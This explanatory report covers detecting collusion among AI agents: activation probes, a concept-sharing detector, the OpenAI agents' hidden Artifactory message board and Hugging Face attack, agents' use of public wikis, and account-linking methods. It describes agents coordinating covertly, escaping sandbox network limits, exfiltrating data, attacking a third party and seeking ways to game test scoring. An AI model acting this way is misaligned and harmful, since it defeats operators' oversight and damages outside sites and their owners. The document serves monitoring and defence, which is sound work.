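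A second pitfall is that a monitor that sees the final vote can find successful collusion by checking whether anyone voted for the colluders' option. This rule had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote and found nothing before it. The AUROC of language models that read the discussion fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to judge before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman say that NARCBench's committee scores have this problem, although the revised NARCBench paper describes taking the Core activations from the three discussion rounds before the vote. A fair test should score every attempt, including failed ones, before the outcome is known.

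The third pitfall is comparing probes with transcript monitors when the transcript contains almost no evidence of collusion. In many committee attempts, for example, no colluder argued for the target in public. The probe trained with refusers caught 77% of these silent attempts at a 1% false-positive rate, but mostly because activations contain traces of the private instruction, which the transcript monitor isn't given.

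Mohsin and Rahman tested whether activations also reflect an agent's decision to collude. They gave agents the same instruction and let each choose whether to join; 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on clear examples of these choices had an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios. When the researchers removed the instruction, the probe still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, so the activations contain information about the decision. But even an improved version of the probe caught only 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-positive rate, and more training examples did not help. Its worst false alarms were honest agents that coordinated in private.

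In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on colluders' replies, so that it voted for the target in 96% of cases without being instructed to. Their probes separated these agents from honestly trained ones with AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.93, but setting a threshold was harder. The first probe flagged every run with the fine-tuned colluders but also 21% to 28% of the honest runs. The second raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive runs. The probes may also have detected traces of the colluders' style left by the training, rather than a goal of colluding.

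Mohsin and Rahman interpret the probes as mostly detecting a collusive goal that the agent has not refused. Detecting such a goal is still useful when the monitor can't see the agent's instructions, for example if an attacker has hidden a collusive instruction in a document the agent reads. An alarm would then give the operator a reason to look for the instruction, but it would be weak evidence that the agent had followed it.

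These results also affect how to interpret the near-perfect scores on card counting. Rose and colleagues checked that a probe trained on two random groups of honest agents finds no difference between them. This rules out some technical errors, but neither group was told to collude, so the check does not test whether the probe detects that instruction. The blackjack games included no agents that refused to collude and no honest agents with a private channel, so the scores do not show how much of the signal comes from the hidden messages and how much from the instructions.

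### Concepts that colluders share

A probe's score doesn't explain what it has detected. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, translated the activations into words instead. They used the Jacobian lens, a method by Wes Gurnee and colleagues. The last layer of a language model converts activations into a score for every possible next token. The lens extends this to earlier layers by estimating how a small change there usually affects the last layer. For layer ℓ, it averages the derivatives over many texts,

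Jℓ = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(layer ℓ),

where h stands for the activations. Combining Jℓ with the model's usual conversion into tokens gives a list of words that the model is disposed to produce, even if it never writes them. The J-space is the part of the activations that a small number of these words can describe.

Molinari and Bettineschi applied the lens to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, in NARCBench's committees. For 86 of 100 colluders, the lens's top words just before they replied included some related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse, compared with 33 of the same 100 agents when they had honest instructions. In 35 of 50 collusive runs, the two colluders shared such a word that neither honest agent had. Only 4 of 50 honest runs had a pair of agents sharing such a word that the other two lacked.

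This comparison includes no refusers, which is the weakness Mohsin and Rahman identified. Some of the colluders' instructions were to invent details and hide their motives, so words such as "mislead" may only reflect those instructions. Words of remorse, which appeared for 51 colluders and 3 honest agents, are harder to explain this way. But language models often apologise when they refuse a request, so such words might well appear for refusers too.

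The card-counting results are stronger because they include an intervention. The agents used "Negative" for a low count and "HOT" for a high one. When the count was low, the receiving agent misread it as high in 2% of hands. This rose to 57% after the researchers swapped the activations for the two labels. Swapping the activations for random pairs of words had no such effect. The agent was therefore using these internal concepts to decode the message.

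Molinari and Bettineschi also built a detector, J-PACT, that needs no labelled examples of collusion. It looks for concepts that two agents share more strongly with each other than with the rest of the group. If zᵢ is the share of concept c in agent i's activations, the strength of sharing between agents i and j is

gᵢⱼ = √(zᵢ zⱼ).

The detector takes the strength of sharing between the two agents, subtracts the average strength between them and the other agents, and counts a negative result as zero. Suppose that "mislead" has shares of 4%, 9%, 1% and 0% in agents A, B, C and D. The strength for A and B is 0.06. Their four links with C and D have strengths of 0.02, 0, 0.03 and 0, which average 0.0125, so the pair's score for this concept is 0.0475. A concept that all four agents share equally scores zero, so ordinary discussion of the task largely cancels out.

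The table compares J-PACT's average AUROC on four models with that of NARCBench's probes, which did learn from labelled examples.

| Environment | J-PACT | NARCBench probes |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Stego | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Transfer | 0.52 | 0.73 |

J-PACT improves as it processes more of the conversation. On Core, its AUROC rose from 0.78 after one round to 0.92 after three. It performs at chance level on Transfer, where it observes each agent only once and the agents have different roles, such as developer and reviewer, possibly because two honest agents with related roles can share concepts that the others lack. Many real teams divide work by role, which limits where the detector is useful.

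When J-PACT raises an alarm in a group of four agents, it also divides them into two pairs. In 99% of detected Core runs, one of these was the colluding pair. J-PACT can't identify which pair is colluding, because it compares each pair against the same set of links between the two. Honest pairs that coordinate in private would be a hard test, since they too should share concepts with each other more than with the rest of the group.

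### Access to model internals

All of these probes need the activations of every agent they check, and only whoever runs the model can record those. Companies that run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can therefore record them. A customer who uses a closed model through an online service normally receives only text, and would have to rely on the provider to run the probe.

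Recording activations also takes storage. Those from Mohsin and Rahman's experiments fill about 120 GB, which is manageable for a study, but the total would grow quickly in daily use. An operator could avoid most of this storage by calculating the scores as the agents write and discarding the activations, but could not later run an improved probe on those conversations.

Groups that mix different models are harder to monitor. A probe trained on one model does not normally work on another, and J-PACT can compare only agents that run on the same model. If the agents come from several providers, perhaps nobody has access to all their activations, and the transcript may be the only evidence that covers the whole group.

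## Why was the message board made by OpenAI's agents recognised so late?

OpenAI's agents wrote in plain English about the message board they used in July 2026, both in their messages and in their chain of thought, so OpenAI did not need their activations to discover it. Staff noticed agents using such a board in late May and again on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. But the people who responded in June let a test continue, and the leaders who handled an outage a week later did not know about the board. No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning during the tests that led to the attack.

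Almost everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' behaviour for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their agreement with OpenAI covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the company's safeguards and its own investigation.

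### The first notes

Artifactory is a JFrog product that stores software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents in sandboxes could install software without contacting the internet directly. The agents shared one login, which let them add files as well as download them. According to OpenAI, an agent first added a file on 20 April 2026.

The first message followed on 12 May. An agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and began to add their own.

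The notes were written in ordinary English and stored in a place OpenAI controlled, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention them setting off any alarm. The agents were supposed to download packages, not upload text, so flagging any text file they uploaded could have exposed the board on its first day.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't say what the team concluded or whom it told, but the team did not make the board's importance clear to the leaders who handled the July outage.

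The delay also affected later models. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of a talk OpenAI gave in August, OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent research model with access to Artifactory on 11 June. It later carried out most of the attack. OpenAI found that training had reinforced improvised communication, which probably made a message board a more obvious idea in July. Developers that overlook a message board during training may therefore train their next model to build one.

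### The June alert and the July outage

On 27 June, a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can break into software through specified flaws. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

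OpenAI's report does not explain this advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the report for leaving out employees' reasoning. The responders may have thought the agents were just doing their job, since a port sweep is unremarkable in a hacking test. But the message board was not part of the job, because OpenAI meant these agents to work in isolation. A written list of approved channels would have made this obvious, since the list for these agents would have been empty.

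Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised administrator account, new storage areas and altered settings. They revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

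The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The repairs dealt with a software flaw and stolen access, as a security team would expect after a break-in. The agents were usually there because they could not solve their tasks, and the repairs did not change that. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July board were among those 198. OpenAI could have used its earlier results to decide which agents to monitor most closely.

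OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that, even after the attack, it at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. Responders who take that view look for the flaw an intruder used, and are less likely to ask why agents with separate tasks are talking to each other.

### The second board and the attack

At 16:01 UTC on 8 July, an agent posted the first message on the rebuilt service. The agents now wrote their messages as directory names instead of in files. Creating a directory required no login, so revoking the old credentials had not stopped them.

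Another board, started at about 23:00 that evening, became the main one. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that most were looking for information about how ExploitGym would score them.

A monitor could have noticed this growth without reading the messages. The part of Artifactory that held the main board had about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. About 1.2 million belonged to the board, and the investigators estimate that fewer than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use. A count of new directories per hour would probably have looked strange long before 20 July.

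The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's own security tool detected unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. The following day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the attack, and OpenAI learned from this that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

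By 19 July, 68 days had passed since the first note and almost 11 days since the first message on the rebuilt service. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came from tools that monitor networks, services or accounts, rather than messages or reasoning. OpenAI was already monitoring the chain of thought in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests.

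### How readable the messages were

Most of the messages themselves needed no decoding. The agents replaced spaces with underscores and abbreviated heavily, but the words are recognisable:

| Message or part of one | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA` | An agent asks for ideas because the flaw it must use leads nowhere |
| `please_HOLD_swarm_I_prepare_safe_exfil` | An agent tells the others to wait while it prepares to copy data out |
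| `I_DECLINE_public_HF_RCE_as_offtask_prodethical` | An agent refuses to run code on Hugging Face's servers, because this is outside its task and unethical |

The agents used the letters "zz" to make these messages appear first, because their usual tool listed directory names in reverse alphabetical order. Anyone at OpenAI who had opened the same list would have seen them at the top.

The agents also shared files, which they usually split into fragments and encoded in base64. The investigators identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them, mostly compressed archives. Many of the rest were incomplete or corrupted. Only 28 were in a standard format for encrypted data.

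The chain of thought was even clearer. When one agent discovered the board, it wrote, "We've found other agents!" Agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but rarely about escaping human attention. Like the text file in the folder of scanned invoices, the board was hidden only by its location. A group trying to hide from its operator would be harder to find, so this case is weak evidence of how well monitors would detect deliberate concealment.

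Many messages were hard to understand without the surrounding transcript, because they referred to other agents, earlier experiments and shared plans. A responder could still have seen that something was wrong without following the plans, because OpenAI had not permitted these agents to exchange any messages.

An honest agent could also have alerted a human. The investigators searched all their transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about the cheating or hacking, and none of them did. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. A simple reporting tool would remove the second obstacle, but most agents on the board seem to have had no wish to report anything.

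### Sorting the messages with AI

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had 1.2 million entries from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. That was far too much to read, so they used software and AI agents to sort it:

1. They selected every entry that began with "zz".
2. They used search patterns to find fragments of files, put them in order and decode them.
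3. They sorted the remaining entries by their opening words, such as "ASK", "HOLD" or "RESULT".
4. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, go through the transcripts twelve times. Each time it looked for a different behaviour, such as deceiving humans, and rated the examples from 1 to 5.
5. Agents running on the same model studied the highest-rated examples and some random ones, then wrote summaries. The investigators checked selected passages themselves.

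The first three steps gave these totals:

| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Fragments of files | 1,048,169 |
| Information and ideas | 37,597 |
| Questions and requests | 19,327 |
| Results | 6,753 |
| Coordination, such as requests to wait | 3,854 |
| Automated logs | 3,146 |
| Unsorted | 81,751 |

Simple patterns were enough to sort about 93% of the entries, and the investigators suspect that most of the rest were also fragments of files. Fragments make up 87% of the table, so an operator who counted entries without joining them would get a poor idea of what the agents were discussing.

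Investigating the incident after it had been missed took about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript. A live monitor should cost much less, because it would not need to reread each transcript a dozen times or produce more than a thousand pages of analysis.

The AI analysis was often unreliable. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

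The investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model, and reading those agents' messages might have encouraged it to side with them. The investigators found no case of deception, but they were not confident that they would have noticed one. Using a different developer's model for some of the analysis would have been a useful check.

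Choosing which transcripts to read mattered as much as analysing them. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later tried to trace about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, and could link only 25% of them to agents in that set. It then searched for transcripts that mentioned the board's location and supplied 1,196, some of which were already in the first set. With the combined set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them. The two tests used different kinds of message, but the improvement is large. Once an operator knows where a board is, a plain text search can find most of the agents that use it.

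Agents also communicated outside the main board, though OpenAI estimates that it held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages they sent through Artifactory in this period. Some agents exchanged files through outside services, and *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes a separate incident on a public wiki.

The records may contain errors. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of their transcripts, although OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see.

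### A steady rate of messages with rising severity

After the incident, OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitors to review one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the run, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

A monitor that only counts incidents would miss such a change. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 training episodes contain unauthorised messages throughout a run, but the serious cases, in which agents share answers, rise from one to eight. An operator should therefore plot each level of severity separately and investigate a rise in the worst category even if the total is steady.

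The finding comes from a single run and depends on an AI monitor's judgement of what is serious. OpenAI published the trend without the underlying counts. It had also used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's recall, which helps the monitor find similar behaviour in old transcripts but makes it harder to know what an ordinary monitor would have noticed at the time.

### Whether present monitoring would have caught the board

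OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed the board openly. The investigators also looked for agents that manipulated their own reasoning to fool the scorer and found none.

The agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, more than 60 hours after the first message on the rebuilt service. If that counts as the breach, a monitor could have taken a day and a half to react to the first message and still have given a day's warning. Monitoring the May training runs could have given far more time. The internal team saw the first board around 26 May, about 46 days before the breach.

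The test was also retrospective. OpenAI knew which behaviour to look for and had used the incident to improve its monitor. If the present system includes those improvements, catching the same incident is weak evidence that it would catch a new one. A fairer test would use incidents that played no part in developing the monitor, and would report how many other alerts the system raised at the same threshold. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate, which matters especially for hacking tests, where innocent agents also write about breaking into computers.

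Paging someone might not have stopped the agents either. The responders on 27 June already knew about the message board and let the test continue. An earlier alert helps only if the people who receive it recognise the danger and have the authority to act.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For its more capable Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use. This closes the gap that left the July tests unmonitored, as long as the agents keep reasoning openly. OpenAI is also adding decoys, which can work even if the agents stop.

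*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that agents again reached the internet without permission, the first such case since OpenAI introduced preventive measures. OpenAI disclosed the case in late September. If it also reports how long its monitors took to raise an alarm, the case will be a better test of the monitoring than the July attack.

### The 30-minute rule

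OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alarm. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding worrying activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false positive. It is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

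On 27 June, the test continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the test unless the staff can show that stopping is unnecessary.

On 19 July, the security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. If the new limits had applied, staff would have received a page by 12:33 and paused the tests by 13:03, before the agents read those secrets.

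It is less certain that the rule would have changed the decision on 27 June. The responders had confirmed that the port sweep and the message board were real, so in that sense the alert was not a false positive. But if they considered such behaviour normal in a hacking test, they might have classed the alert as minor or dismissed it within the half hour. OpenAI is therefore listing the behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs. Under that definition, the board would have been a reason to escalate even if every port sweep was part of the test.

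## How can coordination on outside websites be found?

When agents leave messages on somebody else's website, their operator may not see the messages, and the site's owner may not know who is writing them. The largest known case was discovered because a German wiki kept public records of its edits. Social media companies find coordinated groups by linking accounts that do the same unusual things at nearly the same time, which doesn't require understanding their messages. An operator can use the same method, and also knows which agents are allowed to write and where their answers should come from.

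### The German wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 4 September 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that had received 20 edits in the previous decade.

The agents were answering questions by searching the web, which they were supposed to read but not write to. A task usually had five questions. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and a break of about 43 minutes, but only 65 seconds for a later question. According to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026), agents that reached a question early sometimes posted answers that others later used.

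| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents make their first successful edit and begin to post lists of useful links |
| 2 June | A human moderator notices the pages and cleans them up |
| 16 June | Agents start to message each other directly |
| 21 June | Network addresses linked to OpenAI visit the wiki for the first time |
| 22 June | The edits stop, except for a final burst on 1 and 2 July |

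Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the date of the clean-up and counted about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, or one every 47 seconds. The site normally received two edits a year, so any alarm based on the number of edits would have gone off.

The moderator noticed the agents 19 days before the first recorded visit from OpenAI. But the pages looked like spam, so the moderator had no particular reason to contact an AI company.

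### What the public records showed

DseWiki keeps old versions of its pages, so Von Arx and colleagues could rebuild most of the ones the moderator had deleted. The order of the edits also showed that agents were reading each other's posts. On 20 June, one agent described a way around OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. A reply like this is better evidence of coordination than many unanswered notes.

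The agents used 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). About half the names, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a link with OpenAI. The names alone were weak evidence of that link, since anyone can choose such a name. The number of names also doesn't show how many agents there were, because one agent can use several.

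The researchers also told Reuters that the agents worked at superhuman speed and focused on the kind of technical questions AI companies use in tests (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). The speed suggests automation and the questions suggest an AI developer, but neither identifies the company.

Network addresses helped narrow down where the agents came from. About 98.5% of their edits on DseWiki came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. Visits from addresses linked to OpenAI were more specific evidence. On 26 June alone, 33 such addresses visited the wiki, one day before the security alert that OpenAI's responders traced to the company's own tests. The researchers could see these visits only because the wiki publishes its visitors' addresses, which most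 websites show only to their owners.

OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. The researchers had the posts but not the agents' chain of thought, so they could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing, what the agents thought they were allowed to do, or how so many of them had found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model where to look. OpenAI could test this by finding the first mention of the wiki in each transcript and checking whether the agent found the site through a search or already knew its address.

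The researchers believe OpenAI probably stopped the agents, because their activity collapsed a day after the first visit. That is plausible, but the task could also have ended around then. An address shows which network a visitor used, but it doesn't show what the visitor understood or did next. Investigators with the operator's records can answer such questions more directly. For the Hugging Face attack, METR could trace most of the messages it sampled to the actions that produced them.

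### How outsiders found more sites

Von Arx and colleagues started their search without a particular website in mind. After the Hugging Face attack, they asked the AI model Kimi K3 what kinds of website might let agents write even if their operator allowed them only to read. Its list included early wikis, and the search led to DseWiki.

Once the researchers published their data, others could look for more specific clues. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave an AI agent the data and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases. He was sharing new sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Other investigators searched for identical strings posted at about the same time, or for activity related to the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa (Satter and Seetharaman, *OpenAI's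 rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*).

The sites included a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher set up in 2008, two Polish tech workers' personal websites and a hobbyist site about text editors. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI found 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group found 23. Everyone Reuters spoke to put the number above ten. However, most of the finds Axios describes were only a few posts, and volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company.

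Some clues are more reliable than others. Two unrelated people may choose similar usernames, but they are unlikely to post the same long, meaningless string. A match is also more convincing if the site recorded it before 4 September, because anyone could imitate the agents after the data became public. Searching for known clues finds agents that resemble those already discovered, so it could miss a group that used other names and worked on other questions.

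Some traces are in public request logs rather than in posts. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that recorded tens of thousands of requests for a single news address. The requests contained the agents' queries about crime data, so anyone could read them. A search of wiki edit histories would not have found these queries.

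### What each observer can see

A site's owner can often see much more than the public. After the reports about DseWiki, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its records. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation found attempted edits by OpenAI's agents that were never published, and millions of automated requests. Agents that were probably OpenAI's had also left notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool, but the foundation found no evidence that they had used its sites to coordinate. An outsider could not have established this from the published pages.

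Hugging Face likewise recovered about 17,600 agent actions from its logs, according to the law firm Steptoe. Smaller sites may lack the staff to do this. Wikimedia was concerned about how much effort its investigation had taken, and asked AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify.

| Evidence | Site owner | Outside researcher | Agents' operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | All that the site keeps, including unpublished edits | Public posts and edit histories | All posts, if it logs outgoing requests in full |
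| Network addresses | Those of every visitor | Only those the site publishes | Those its own agents use |
| Activity on other sites | None | Whatever a search can find | Every site its agents contact |
| Identity of the writer | A name and an address | Usually only a name | The exact agent, model and task |
| What the agent was allowed to do | Only the site's own rules | A guess based on the posts | The full instructions |
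| Chain of thought | None | None | Available where the operator keeps it |

The operator has the best evidence but may not be looking at it. On a quiet site, the site's owner is most likely to notice that something is wrong, as DseWiki's moderator did. The operator could publish a contact address for reports of strange agent activity and have staff compare each report with its network logs. This would connect what owners notice with the operator's evidence at little cost.

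### OpenAI's response

OpenAI first told Reuters that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen. It added that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and so would not have belonged in its report on the attack. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks.

The next day, OpenAI published a statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full. The company said it had considered the case similar to examples it had already shared of misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what its developers intend. It also said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such cases, and promised a framework.

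The owner of a particular wiki would not know to check its logs from a general account of agents misusing the internet, though the comparison with earlier examples may fairly describe the agents' behaviour. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but according to Nolan it would not say when.

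On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of concerning behaviour. In one case, agents instructed to use only local files could not open one another's files, so they uploaded them to public websites (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides which cases to publish. For detection, the most useful disclosure would be a list of affected sites with dates and network addresses, which site owners could compare with their own records.

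### Linking accounts without reading their messages

Volunteers searched several websites by hand for the same odd string, and social media companies have automated this kind of search. Like spam, posts from thousands of fake accounts can vary in wording but still have to promote the same pages, and the accounts often share network addresses.

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) used this in SynchroTrap, a system they described in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*. It works roughly as follows:

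1. Record each action as an account, a time and an object, such as the page the account liked or the network address it used.
2. Match two accounts' actions if they involve the same object and happen within a short time of each other.
3. Calculate what share of the two accounts' actions match, and link the accounts if the share is high enough.
4. Look for large groups of linked accounts.

At Facebook and Instagram, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts and 1,156 large campaigns within a month.

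Links can also join accounts that have little to do with each other. If A resembles B, and B resembles C, all three may end up in one group even if A and C have nothing in common. A useful check is the group's density, the share of possible links that actually exist. For n accounts with m links,

density = 2m / (n(n − 1)).

Twenty accounts have 190 possible pairs. If 171 of these pairs are linked, the density is 0.9, and the accounts probably have something in common. If each account is linked only to the next one in a chain, there are 19 links and the density is 0.1.

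In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021) linked accounts that had used the same names, posted the same images, written the same hashtags in the same order or shared the same posts. When they compared shared posts, they gave popular ones less weight because many unrelated people share those.

### Similar agents with the same task

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity. If A and B are the sets of pages that two agents visited, it is the number of pages they have in common divided by the number that either visited:

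J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose two agents visit ten pages each and have eight in common. Together they have visited 10 + 10 − 8 = 12 different pages, so the similarity is 8/12, or about 0.67.

When two agents are looking up the same statistic, their use of the same website means very little, because a search engine will send both to the same government site. The same overlap between two strangers on a social network would be remarkable. Acting at the same time may also mean little. If the operator starts a thousand agents at noon and gives them all 65 seconds for the second question, they will visit the same pages within the same minute without communicating.

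A shared visit to a nearly unused wiki is different. Consider a second pair that also has eight pages in common, but one of them is the wiki. The Jaccard similarity is again 0.67. To separate the pairs, the operator can remove the pages that the task explains, or give each page a weight based on its rarity,

w = ln(N / n),

where N is the number of agents and n the number that visited the page. Suppose that 5,000 of 10,000 agents visited each task page, which gives it a weight of 0.69, and that ten visited the wiki, which gives it a weight of 6.9.

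| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in common | 8 task pages | 7 task pages and the wiki |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Jaccard similarity without the shared task pages | 0 | 0.20 |
| Total weight of the pages in common | 5.5 | 11.8 |

The wiki counts for as much as ten task pages. An edit should count for more than a visit, since a search result can lead an honest agent to an obscure page but rarely gives it a reason to write there. Edits close together in time are further evidence. At DseWiki's normal rate of 20 edits in ten years, the chance of an unrelated edit in the hour after a given one is about 0.02%. Real edits are not fully independent, because people often return to fix a typing error, but edits from two different accounts in the same hour would still be unusual.

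The operator should calculate the weight from a period before the agents arrived. If 3,700 of the 10,000 agents were using the wiki, its weight would fall to 0.99, and the message board would look like an ordinary popular website because so many agents had joined it. The operator should also measure the rarity of individual pages rather than whole sites. Steptoe describes tests at AISI in which separate runs, most of them with Anthropic's Mythos 5, used a public GitHub repository as a message board. GitHub is one of the sites software agents visit most, but few agents have a reason to visit the same little-known repository.

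Operators may find it more useful to rank web pages than pairs of agents. A group of 10,000 agents has about 50 million pairs, but DseWiki could have appeared near the top of a single list of pages that many agents visited and no task required. OpenAI intends most of its agents in training and testing to work in isolation, so even a small group that keeps returning to such a page would be worth checking.

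### Coordinated accounts run by AI

AI can now run the accounts that these methods were designed to catch. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns that such accounts can vary their wording and behave more like independent people, which makes filters for copied text less useful. It recommends continuous monitoring for unusual patterns of coordination.

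Those patterns appear in simulations. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Ye and colleagues had AI agents run an influence campaign on a simulated social network. As the agents became better organised, their network grew denser and they promoted each other's posts in closer unison. Agents that only knew which others shared their goal coordinated almost as closely as those that discussed and voted on a plan.

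Agents may therefore form a dense group because they have the same goal, even if they planned nothing together. Operators face this problem constantly because they give many agents the same goal. The best comparison is with agents that had the same task and started at the same time but could not contact each other. If the unrestricted agents form much denser groups, communication is a likely reason, and the pages they share are a good place to look for it.

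### Forbidden writes and unexplained answers

If an agent has permission only to read, a single successful write is reason enough to investigate, without measuring similarity. OpenAI had blocked the normal ways of posting, but some old websites also accept edits in unusual ways. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, describes this as a gap in read-only internet controls. A monitor that examines only the form of a request can miss the same edits as the block, so it should also check whether the page changed. This is easy on a wiki, because the operator can compare the time and text of each new edit with the agents' outgoing requests.

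An agent that only reads the board makes no forbidden write, but its answers may show that it used the board. The operator can search the transcript for where an answer first appeared, which is normally a source page or a calculation. If it first appeared on a wiki page that another agent had edited ten minutes earlier, the operator has found both the message and its reader. If the transcript shows no source for the answer, the agent may have remembered it from training, guessed it or received it through a channel that the log does not cover.

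Citations need a similar check. Another of OpenAI's six reports describes a model that answered a question with a program and had no web page to cite, so it uploaded a file and cited that. A monitor could have caught this by checking whether the cited page was created after the agent started work.

Shared wrong answers are often better evidence of coordination than shared right ones, as teachers who check exams for copying know. If 80% of agents answer a question correctly on their own, two independent agents will both get it right 64% of the time. If only one agent in 1,000 gives a particular wrong answer, two independent agents will both give it once in a million pairs. But agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the operator should measure how common each wrong answer is among isolated copies of that model.

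### Decoy files

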